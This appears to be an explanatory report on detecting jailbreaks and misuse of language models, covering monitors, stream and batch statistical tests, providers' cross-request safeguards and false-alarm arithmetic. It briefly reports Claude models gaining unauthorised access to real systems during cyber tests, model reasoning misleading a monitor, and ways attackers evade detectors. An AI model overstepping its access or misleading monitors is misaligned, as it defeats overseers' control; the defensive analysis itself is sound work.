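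A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged 1% of the model's actions when it read the model's reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Those cases involved an AI agent acting on its own, not a user with a jailbreak, but they suggest that a monitor can do better with less context. Self-assessment can't easily take advantage of this, because it saves compute by reusing the conversation exactly as the model processed it. Removing the persuasive parts would mean processing the rest again.

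Other evidence suggests that a model can recognise harm even when it fails to refuse. *Prefix Probing* (2025) reports that in about 5% of cases, a model judged content harmful when asked to act as a safety gate but still gave a toxic answer. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post, argues that leading models detect misuse relatively well with only a basic prompt but lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning roughly that their behaviour doesn't follow from their own judgements. The activation studies are consistent with this, since traces of a harmful request often remain in a model's middle layers when a jailbreak succeeds.

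If recognising harm and refusing are partly separate abilities, a jailbreak that defeats one may leave the other intact. However, a model acting as a safety gate judges the content in a fresh context, without seeing an attacker's story and its own answer. *Prefix Probing* concludes that a model's internal judgement is not enough and that developers still need explicit detection of harmful content.

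Two features of Anthropic's method should reduce the bias, though neither guarantees success. Anthropic trains Claude specifically to make these assessments. The first question is whether the user's request was potentially harmful, so Claude can flag a conversation without finding fault with its own answer. In the live-blocking test, the closest thing to a direct trial, 54% of attacks still succeeded. With feedback that the background system withholds, determined attackers often found a single prompt that drew a harmful answer and also passed Claude's review.

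According to 凤凰网, self-assessment has two further weaknesses: Claude inherits any blind spots of the model that taught it, and a future model that deceived users in its answers could also lie in its assessments. Both are reasons to keep an independent check. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several, and O'Shei recommends pairing it with fixed controls that a model can't get around by argument.

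### Detectors that score answers as merely unusual

In principle, an operator could fit an anomaly detector to a model's ordinary answers and flag departures from them, without defining harm. This might work, since one model's answers vary less in style than the prompts of millions of users. But a successful jailbreak may produce a clear, well-organised chemistry explanation that differs from a harmless one only in what it explains.

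Little of the published work discussed here tests the idea. Piet and colleagues describe earlier detectors that read answers as judging toxicity. The closest experiments are T3's test on preferred and rejected answers and Johnston and colleagues' test with rephrased questions. Both gave chance-level results, but neither used jailbreaks, so it is unknown how well such a detector would catch them.

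## Watching many requests together

Most of the detectors that judge one prompt at a time miss too many attacks when the threshold is strict enough for a large public service. MTK, for example, caught only 19% of GCG attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A monitor that adds up these weak signals over many requests can do much better if it can identify which requests belong together.

### Why weak signals add up

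Suppose an attacker sends 40 GCG prompts from one account. At that threshold, MTK will flag about eight of them, while a harmless user who sends 40 prompts will usually get no flags. An operator who investigated only accounts with three or more flags in 40 prompts would catch the attacker 98.8% of the time, and only about 1 harmless user in 100,000 would be investigated by chance.

This calculation assumes that flags are independent, but they rarely are. Someone who works all day in a rare language may get a flag for every prompt, so three flags may mean only that the person has an unusual job. An attacker's near-identical prompts aren't independent either, so the detector may miss all 40.

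Repetition can itself be evidence of an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits the same prompt with small changes, often hundreds of times, until a version succeeds. Hundreds of near-copies from one account stand out, even though each may look unremarkable alone. Network intrusion detectors use the same principle when they profile a user's activity over days instead of judging single connections.

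### How Persist-3 tests a stream of attacks

Qian and colleagues propose Persist-3, a test that pools evidence to check only whether recent attack prompts come from a method the operator already knows. To use it, the operator needs a collection of prompts from each known method.

The test uses the activations that a prompt produces in the model under attack, before the model answers. It compresses them to at most 32 numbers to avoid estimating a huge covariance matrix from few examples. For each known method *k*, it then computes *S*ₖ(*x*), the prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance from that method's prompts, using their average and covariance.

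A distance of 50 may be ordinary for one method and extreme for another. The test therefore turns each distance into a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of the method's own prompts that lie at least as far out. To calculate it, the operator holds back *n*ₖ calibration prompts from the fitting and measures their distances, *R*ₖ,ᵢ. Then

*p*ₖ(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration prompts with *R*ₖ,ᵢ ≥ *S*ₖ(*x*)) / (*n*ₖ + 1)

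If 4 of 99 calibration prompts lie at least as far out as the new one, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. When the new prompt comes from method *k*, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 distances, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five furthest out. This is true whether or not the distances follow a bell curve.

A single p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence, since one in twenty prompts from a known method will have a p-value that low. Persist-3 therefore takes −log *p*, which grows as *p* shrinks, and averages it over the ten most recent prompts:

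*C*ₖ = (1/10) Σ −log *p*ₖ(*x*)

It does this for every known method and keeps the smallest average. The alarm goes off if that minimum stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

In the main test, the threshold was 2.556. About 1 in 13 prompts from a known method would score that high, but ten such prompts, if independent, would average that high only about once in 6,500 tries. Ten mildly odd prompts are therefore far stronger evidence than one.

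Raising an alarm only after three threshold crossings in a row removes many isolated false alarms, so the operator can use a lower threshold. In a test on short streams with the same limits on false alarms, this raised the detection rate from 38% to 47%.

### Why the test takes the minimum

Suppose the operator knows two methods, A and B. Prompts from A have an average −log *p* of about 1.0 against A, the expected value when every p-value is equally likely. Against B, their p-values are around 0.01, which gives an average of 4.6. Prompts from B show the reverse pattern.

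| Last ten prompts | Average against A | Average against B | Minimum | Above 2.556? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 | No |
| All from B | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| All from a new method | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Five from A, then five from B | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Yes, wrongly |

With the minimum, the test raises an alarm only when no known method fits the prompts. If it raised an alarm whenever any known method failed to fit, every stream from A would set it off, because those prompts don't fit B.

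As the last row of the table shows, Persist-3 can raise an alarm just after an attacker switches from method A to method B. It averages before it takes the minimum, so a single method has to fit all ten prompts, and neither A nor B fits a mix of the two. These alarms stop once 12 prompts from B have arrived, because three overlapping windows of ten cover 12 prompts. Qian's team ran 10,640 short streams that switched between known methods, and 507 of them raised an alarm after the switch, always within the first 11 prompts.

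Taking the minimum for each prompt before averaging would largely avoid this error. But in a follow-up test, that version detected only 40.0% of new methods, compared with 45.2% for Persist-3.

### Results on unseen attack methods

Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods, including GCG, automated search programs and human-written jailbreaks, on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They held out one method at a time. In the main test, each stream contained 1,000 prompts and switched to the held-out method after the first 500.

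The team set the thresholds using only known methods. They allowed alarms on at most 1% of validation streams that used a single known method and at most 5% of those that switched between known methods.

They compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which keeps a running total, *R*, over the whole stream:

*R*ₜ = (1 + *R*ₜ₋₁) × (1 + λ(1 − 2*p*))

Here *p* is the prompt's largest p-value against any known method, plus a margin for calibration error, and λ controls how strongly each prompt counts. If no known method fits the prompt well, *p* is below 0.5 and the factor on the right is above 1. A long run of slightly odd prompts can therefore produce a large total.

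| Test | How far back it looks | Switches to an unseen method detected |
|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 12 prompts | 45.8% |
| SR-DKW | The whole stream | 64.8% |
| SR-DKW, shortened | 10 prompts | 37.7% |

Neither Persist-3 nor the full SR-DKW raised an alarm on any of 1,835 test streams from a single known method. Both raised false alarms less than 1% of the time on switches between known methods. SR-DKW's advantage seems to come from its long memory, since it did much worse with a shorter one. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only eleven attack methods, with 95% confidence intervals of 34% to 63% for Persist-3 and 49% to 79% for SR-DKW.

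A detector with a long memory can also raise more false alarms as streams get longer. In a follow-up, Qian's team kept the thresholds fixed while lengthening streams of known attacks from 40 prompts to 1,000. The share of streams with a false alarm rose from 0 to 14.8% for SR-DKW, but only from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3. Before setting a threshold for SR-DKW, an operator would need to know roughly how long its streams will be.

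Methods that differed more from the known ones were much easier to detect. For each held-out method, the team calculated the average −log *p* under the best-fitting known method and subtracted the threshold. This margin had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate. Only the nearest known method matters, so a new attack that closely resembles one known method will probably go undetected, even if it looks nothing like the others.

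The high correlation is unsurprising because the margin is calculated from the same quantity that triggers the alarm. It confirms that the test works as designed and identifies which attacks the test will miss. Qian and colleagues also prove that, in the extreme case where a new method produces the same pattern of p-values as a known one, no test that relies on those p-values can tell them apart, however long the stream.

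This weakness may matter less when a learned filter is also in place. Piet's retrained filter worked well on attacks that developed gradually from known ones but failed on abruptly different ones, which Persist-3 should detect most easily.

### What the alarms add to existing filters

Qian's team also replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2 to see what the two monitors would add to MTK and PromptGuard 2. Once a monitor raised an alarm, the system sent that prompt and all later ones in the stream for stricter review. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each combination blocked.

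| Existing detector | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points are less impressive than they look. The team counted every attack sent for review as blocked, so adding a monitor could never make the results worse. The monitors sent an extra 8% to 16% of prompts for review, and only 5% to 8% of these were successful attacks. Successful attacks made up about 6% of all prompts in these streams, so the extra reviews were not clearly better targeted than a random selection.

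As a control, the team pooled each detector's own risk scores over ten prompts in the same way, which blocked no additional attacks. But the control had to meet a limit on false alarms that Persist-3 exceeded in this experiment, so the comparison doesn't settle whether knowing the attack methods helps.

The main limitation is that the streams contained only attack prompts, so a "false alarm" in these experiments means that the test flagged a known attack method as new. Nobody measured how often it would go off on harmless traffic. If an operator ran it on all traffic, it would probably go off constantly, because ordinary prompts don't fit any known attack method either.

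A filter would therefore have to pick out suspected attacks first, and the attacks it missed would never reach Persist-3. In the replay, the monitors received every attack, including those the existing detectors had let through, and the reported gains depend on that access. In practice, Persist-3 may be more useful for alerting an operator that attackers have changed methods than for catching what a filter misses.

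The test also needs a separate stream for each attacker. When streams switched between known methods every five prompts, as they might if several attackers' prompts arrived together, 61% of the streams triggered a false alarm. With a switch every 40 prompts, only 2.7% did. Mixing prompts can also hide new attacks. When three prompts from a new method alternated with three from a known one, Persist-3 raised an alarm in only 8% of the new method's turns, compared with 45% when each turn lasted 12 prompts. Even with the shorter turns, it caught the new method at least once in 61% of streams.

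### Comparing a batch with ordinary traffic

A two-sample test needs no examples of attacks. It checks whether a batch of incoming prompts and a reference sample of ordinary ones could have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (2018) studied this approach as a general way to detect changes in a machine-learning system's incoming data, reducing the data to fewer dimensions before applying a statistical test.

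*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies the idea to a language model's activations. The test's reference sample contains no attacks, so the test is an anomaly detector in the strict sense, unlike Persist-3. The paper argues for monitoring batches because research on automated attacks has found that repeated attempts can get past even the strongest defences that judge each interaction separately.

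Harmless traffic heavily dilutes the attacks, but a large batch can still reveal them. Suppose a monitor measures one feature that has a standard deviation of 1 among harmless prompts and averages 3 higher among attacks. If 1% of prompts are attacks, the batch average rises by only 0.03. In a batch of 10,000 prompts, the average varies by about 0.01 by chance, so a shift three times that size would stand out.

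If only 0.1% of prompts are attacks, the monitor needs a million prompts to get equally strong evidence, and 1,000 attacks will have gone through by then. A test that looks for a small cluster of unusual prompts, instead of a shift in the average, may need fewer prompts.

The new test adapts to the data instead of relying on a fixed rule. On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. That is encouraging, but whether it would work on real traffic depends on how small a share of requests attacks can make up and still be detected, which this comparison doesn't show.

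The test also identifies which features of the activations distinguish the batch from the reference sample. This could help an analyst find the prompts responsible, since an alarm about 10,000 prompts is otherwise hard to act on. On the jailbreak dataset, these features separated prompts that wrap the request in elaborate framing from prompts that ask directly. Harmless prompts divided the same way, so a sudden increase in elaborately framed but harmless prompts might also set off the test.

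Large batches worsen this problem because even trivial differences become statistically significant. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) warns that tests for changes in data raise false alarms over minor, harmless differences. Its alternative gives each item an outlier score and tests whether the new batch is substantially worse than the reference, not merely different. For a language model, though, an increase in outliers could still come from harmless users with unusual requests.

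### What companies monitor across requests

Deployed systems also look for patterns across requests. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models, even for most business customers that had used Claude with zero data retention. Anthropic argues that its classifiers can detect some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion, only by examining many requests together.

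Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is a compromise that Anthropic announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta in November. Customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities.

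When these systems find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case for the customer's security team to investigate. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alert contains no prompts or answers, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't review the conversations. She cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A monitor that saw only one of those tasks could easily have missed the attack.

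EFS also checks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, perhaps the most natural use for anomaly detection. A thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The monitor therefore has to detect a change in the account's behaviour. That change needn't involve a jailbreak, however, and much of the rest of EFS may consist of learned filters that process more traffic at once.

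OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the same reason for it, which is that attackers may probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. The systems differ mainly in who can see what.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
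|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer | The customer |
| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| What the AI company's staff can see | Conversations, through a controlled process | No conversations | The type and severity of the alert |

OpenAI reserves the right to make exceptions. After notifying a customer in writing, it can keep conversations that its classifiers flag and let staff read them if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

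None of these announcements gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the systems work. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window in EFS. An attacker who spread an operation over a period longer than the window might escape notice.

### Privacy and linked accounts

Keeping conversations private makes it harder to use an alert to improve a filter. Under EFS, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversation, and the company doesn't use the data to train its classifiers. Anthropic may therefore be able to use a new jailbreak in a customer's traffic to improve the filter only if the customer reports it. The customer's security team knows which work it has authorised, but it has probably seen far fewer jailbreaks than Anthropic.

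Sending alerts to the customer also works better when someone has stolen the customer's credentials than when the customer itself is misusing the model. OpenAI's arrangement partly addresses this, because OpenAI can act on the type and severity of an alert. But it then has to decide without seeing the evidence, and a customer that wants to appeal may have to share the conversations the system was designed to keep private. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals among the challenges such systems face.

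Pooling evidence also requires the monitor to group the right requests. If the attacker with 40 GCG prompts sends each from a different account, no account will reach three flags. Grouping too many requests together fails as well. Suppose the 40 prompts come through an app that sends 100,000 prompts under a single customer account. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the app's harmless prompts will produce about 100 flags. That number will typically vary by about 10, so the attacker's eight additional flags will be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

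Anthropic and OpenAI both describe looking for misuse that spans accounts, but their announcements don't explain how they link accounts to the same attacker. Storing each customer's data separately probably makes this harder. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stay in its environment, according to Pogorelec. An attacker using credentials stolen from several companies could therefore appear as small, apparently unrelated anomalies.

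## False alarms when attacks are rare

Alarm precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are attacks. It can't be calculated from the detection rate and the false-positive rate alone, because the first is measured only on attacks and the second only on harmless requests. If harmless requests outnumber attacks by 100,000 to one, a detector that flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests raises 100 false alarms for every attack.

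### Deriving alarm precision

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a request is an attack once a detector has flagged it:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm)

P(attack) is the base rate, *b*, and P(alarm | attack) is the detection rate, *d*. An alarm can come from an attack, with probability *bd*, or from a harmless request, with probability (1 − *b*)*f*, where *f* is the false-positive rate. Adding the two gives P(alarm), so

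alarm precision = *bd* / ( *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f* )

When attacks are rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so the ratio of real alarms to false ones is about *bd*/*f*. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate *f* can be no higher than about the base rate *b* times the detection rate *d*.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flags 9,999 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Many people would guess 99% because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

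### Two intrusions in a million log records

Axelsson then applied the formula to a small computer installation with a few dozen users. He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
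| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

If the day's records are grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, a detector that catches every attack raises two real alarms a day. It also raises one false alarm a day at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, or 100 at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Missing 30% of attacks lowers precision by only eight percentage points, while the higher false-positive rate makes the alarms nearly worthless. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise attacks, limits an intrusion detector's performance.

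It is harder to establish how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cited advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle electronic alarms during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

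Most published detectors of the time did not meet Axelsson's requirement. Every result he classed as anomaly detection had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high, although these results came from only two detectors in one study. The best signature detector in a large US military test came close to his requirement, but the detectors in that test caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new.

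One partial exception was a detector that monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It learned the usual sequences of calls from a few Unix programs and came close to the required rate. Such a program probably does much the same things every day, which makes its ordinary behaviour far easier to learn than a whole network's.

### A hundred attacks in 10 million conversations

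The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of its 10 million conversations are attacks and that a detector catches 80% of them.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | about 100,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| 8 in a million | 80 | about 80 | 50% |

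At a 1% false-positive rate, which many studies treat as strict, a reviewer would have to read about 1,250 flagged conversations for each attack. Reading all the flagged conversations would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 8 in every million harmless conversations.

The table's figures are also too optimistic because they use a detection rate of 80% throughout. MTK's detection rate on GCG attacks, for example, fell from 74% to 19% between the first two thresholds. If all 100 attacks were GCG attacks, tightening the threshold would remove 90% of the false alarms but also about three-quarters of the correct ones. Alarm precision would rise only from 0.07% to 0.19%.

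A good filter increases the share of false alarms from any detector that runs behind it. If attackers try 2,000 jailbreaks and the filter stops 1,900, 100 reach the detector. If a better filter lets only 20 through, the detector raises about as many false alarms as before, but its real alarms fall by four-fifths.

Few published tests are large enough to show that a detector meets such a requirement. To be 95% confident that a detector's false-positive rate is no higher than 8 in a million, a team would need to test it on about 375,000 harmless prompts and get no false alarms. Learning to Detect, the detector for models that accept images, was tested on about 100 safe inputs. Alon and Kamfonas used about 26,000 harmless prompts and got two or three false alarms, which implies a rate about 12 times that limit.

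Testing on real traffic would also require someone to read every flagged conversation to find out which alarms were false, because 375,000 conversations would contain about four attacks at the example's base rate.

### Adding a second check

An operator can run a slower, more accurate check on the conversations that the first detector flags. Suppose this second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. If the first detector has a 1% false-positive rate, 72 of the original real alarms and about 1,000 of the false ones remain. A person would then have about 1,070 conversations to read, and about 1 in 15 would be an attack.

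This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is optimistic. The second check's 1% error rate would probably come from a test on ordinary harmless requests, but in use the check would run only on requests that another detector had already flagged, which are likely to be harder to classify.

In tests of MTK, a rival detector called SelfDefend flagged harmless prompts with alarming words about 11 times as often as ordinary instructions. If the second check in the example also had a false-alarm rate 11 times higher on the requests it received, about 11,000 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

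Assuming that a second check would keep 90% of the real alarms may be just as optimistic. The anomaly detector is supposed to catch attacks that a learned filter missed, so a second check trained on examples similar to the filter's could easily dismiss them as harmless too.

False alarms should overlap less when the checks test for different things. A question about medieval salt taxes may be unusual enough to trigger an anomaly detector, but a check for harmful content will clear it. This is a good argument for using an anomaly detector and a harmful-content check in sequence, provided the harmful-content check can detect harm in a disguised conversation.

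Anthropic uses two stages to monitor its own staff's AI agents. The system looks for deception and sabotage by the model, not jailbreaks, but it faces the same trade-off. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185. In two cases, it also discarded most of the true positives. Applied to the chatbot example, those figures would leave about 540 false alarms and fewer than 40 real attacks. That precision is similar to the 1 in 15 above, but the system would miss more than 60 of the 100 attacks.

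### Searching 133 million exchanges

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 contractors generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts afterwards.

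Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flagged harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

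The model flagged about 9 transcripts per million exchanges. That looks close to the rate the chatbot example requires, but the share of transcripts flagged must have been higher because one transcript can contain many exchanges. The model also looked for one well-defined kind of harm, whereas an anomaly detector would have had to flag anything unusual that 50,000 people wrote.

Most of these alarms probably flagged dangerous content correctly, because red-teamers try to get dangerous answers. They were false alarms only because the people asking had permission. Anthropic could discard 95% of the flagged transcripts because it knew who had written them. An operator of a public chatbot usually can't do that, so it would have to read many more conversations or guess at each user's purpose.

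The search found no misuse, so we also can't tell how much it would have caught. If none of the contractors attempted any, even a detector that catches all misuse would have had an alarm precision of zero.

Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents gives better evidence that a staged search can find very rare events. The company was looking for tests in which Claude had broken into real systems over the internet. Anthropic says it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found all four already-known incidents, which involved seven test runs in total, and no others as severe. An earlier search had missed one of the four because it covered only about 141,000 transcripts.

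The seven runs were about one in every 69 million transcripts. However, the first scan could safely discard 98% of them only because every incident had to involve internet access. A novel jailbreak may have no such feature that an operator can name in advance.

### Why anomaly detectors rarely reached real networks

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but hardly any were in everyday use. In *Outside the Closed World*, the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that this was because intrusion detection is harder for machine learning than the tasks where it had succeeded, such as recommending products or filtering spam. Their argument has four main premises, some of which apply better to chatbot traffic than others.

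Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding meaningful novelty. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, so it can compare a new message with each. An anomaly detector has only ordinary examples and treats anything unlike them as suspect. That works when the examples cover everything ordinary, but no sample of real network traffic does. They thought machine learning might be more useful for finding variations on known attacks.

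The jailbreak research mostly supports this premise. Piet's retrained filter handled variations on known attacks well, and both Learning to Detect and ALERT rely on examples of plain harmful requests. But the premise doesn't always hold, since perplexity filters catch nearly all GCG attacks without any examples of them, while Piet's filter missed most.

Unusual activity is not necessarily malicious. A network detector may correctly report that a computer has sent far more data than usual without showing whether someone is stealing files or backing them up. Sommer and Paxson called this difference between a statistical anomaly and a useful report the "semantic gap."

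The gap exists for chatbots too, since some harmless prompts had very high perplexity. It should be easier to close, though, because a person or another model can read the conversation and judge what the user wants. That wouldn't settle every case, because a user who lies about being authorised can write exactly what an authorised user would.

Privacy can remove this advantage. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) explains that encryption and privacy concerns have made it harder for network monitors to inspect the contents of traffic. An AI company that promises not to read its customers' conversations has a similar problem.

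Sommer and Paxson pointed out that ordinary network traffic varies enormously even within a single network, often in sudden bursts, which makes it hard to give a detector a stable definition of normal. A public chatbot's traffic probably varies even more. It includes fiction, code, homework and medical questions in many languages, and a request that is unusual for one person may be routine for another.

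Anomaly detection is more promising for a chatbot built for one job. Customers of a toll-road company mostly ask about tolls, so a request for a role-play in Zulu would stand out. Similarly, in network security, Rimmer and colleagues describe a tool called Zeek that detects some attacks on websites by looking for unusual characters in the text a browser sends to a web page. This text often has a narrow expected format, which the attack has to break. But an operator with a narrow chatbot could also refuse everything outside its subject, and would then need an anomaly detector less.

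The last premise, that errors are unusually harmful, applies least well to chatbots. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. But a false intrusion alarm takes up an expert's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage, so Sommer and Paxson concluded that an intrusion detector has to be far more accurate than a book recommender.

A missed jailbreak can also do serious harm if it gives someone real help with a weapon. But the harm from a false alarm on a chatbot varies widely, depending on how the operator chooses to respond. The operator might refuse the request, pass it to another model, or store a note that nobody reads unless similar ones accumulate. Language models can now also do some of the reading that made network alarms expensive to investigate in 2010.

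### Aggregated profiles

Sommer and Paxson found some anomaly detection in real use. These systems kept statistical profiles of heavily aggregated traffic, such as the volume of data per hour or the number of connections from each source. These totals are much steadier than individual connections and follow regular daily and weekly patterns, so a large departure is less likely to be ordinary variation. The systems also had narrower aims than the research prototypes, which were meant to detect any kind of attack.

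Network monitors often aggregate traffic into "flows", which summarise an exchange between two machines by its duration, size and similar measurements. Rimmer and colleagues consider flows better suited to anomaly detection than the contents of individual packets, which are used mostly for signature detection. They also note that intrusion detectors still regularly raise false alarms after 40 years of work, so aggregation has helped but has not eliminated them.

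A chatbot operator would naturally count flags by account. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten each, except that five attackers make 20 attempts each. The detector flags 19% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless conversations, as MTK did with GCG, and the operator investigates any account with at least three flags.

If flags are independent, the operator would catch an average of 3.8 of the five attackers, with about a 1 in 9 chance of investigating at least one harmless account. About 97% of alarms would be real, compared with about 0.2% if the operator investigated every flag separately.

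The result depends almost entirely on how false alarms are spread among users. Suppose 1,000 of a million harmless accounts belong to people with unusual work, and the detector flags 30% of their conversations. The overall false-positive rate can still be 0.1%, since these people account for about 3,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. But about 617 of these people will have at least three flags. Fewer than 1% of the accounts under investigation would then belong to attackers.

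An overall false-positive rate alone can't distinguish these two situations. To estimate the precision of account-level alarms, a company needs to know how many harmless users trigger repeated alarms. It could reduce that number by comparing each account with its own past behavior. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers that own them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

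### How many alarms analysts can handle

Companies already have teams that review security alerts all day, usually in a security operations centre. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false. Vectra sells security products meant to reduce this burden, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

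*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, reports an even less encouraging result from one large centre, which could link only about 0.01% of its daily alerts to real attacks. This need not contradict the Vectra figure, because an alert can be right that somebody broke a security rule even though no attack took place. Similarly, most of the flags on Anthropic's contractor traffic were probably right about the content.

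Both figures are far below the 50% that Axelsson already considered too low, but companies still run these detectors. Teams manage partly by not investigating most alerts. Analysts also learn to ignore classes of alert that usually have an innocent local explanation. This is a sensible way to save time, but an attacker who triggers only those alerts may go unnoticed.

Hospitals have also had trouble with false alarms. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms in clinical settings are invalid, and a US safety organisation has ranked alarm hazards first among health technology dangers.

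The Vectra figures imply that an average team deals with about 1,480 alerts a day. At that pace, the 100,000 alarms in the chatbot example would take about 68 days, while the roughly 1,070 left after an ideal second check would take less than a day. If the 10 million conversations were one day's traffic, the team would need the second check to keep up, and even then would only just manage.

Automated triage can reduce the load further. *CORTEX* (2025) describes tools that learn from analysts' past decisions, then close harmless alerts and pass on critical ones. Some of these tools have cut workloads substantially while missing few real attacks. But purely statistical tools can fail on unfamiliar patterns, which anomaly detectors are supposed to catch. Flagging a novel jailbreak is useless if the triage tool closes the alert because analysts have always dismissed similar ones.

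Analysts can also work faster when an alert comes with a reason. The only long-term study of language model use in a working security centre found that analysts used the models mainly to understand alerts and gather context, not to make the final decision. It recommends that such tools present evidence instead of suggesting decisions. An anomaly score alone provides little evidence or context. Showing the passage that raised the score, or the kinds of ordinary request that the flagged request differs from most, would probably save analysts more time than a small improvement in AUROC.

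### How the response changes the tolerable rate

There is no single acceptable false-positive rate, because it depends on what an alarm sets in motion. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged conversation is an attack. Let *H* be the harm that acting on an attack prevents, and *C* the cost of acting on a harmless conversation. Acting is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If stopping an attack is worth 1,000 times as much as avoiding a wrongful refusal, *p* has to exceed about 0.1%. In the chatbot example, alarm precision is 0.08% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which falls just short. At 0.1% it would be 0.8% if detection stayed at 80%, which is comfortably enough on average, though the least suspicious of the flagged conversations might still not be worth blocking.

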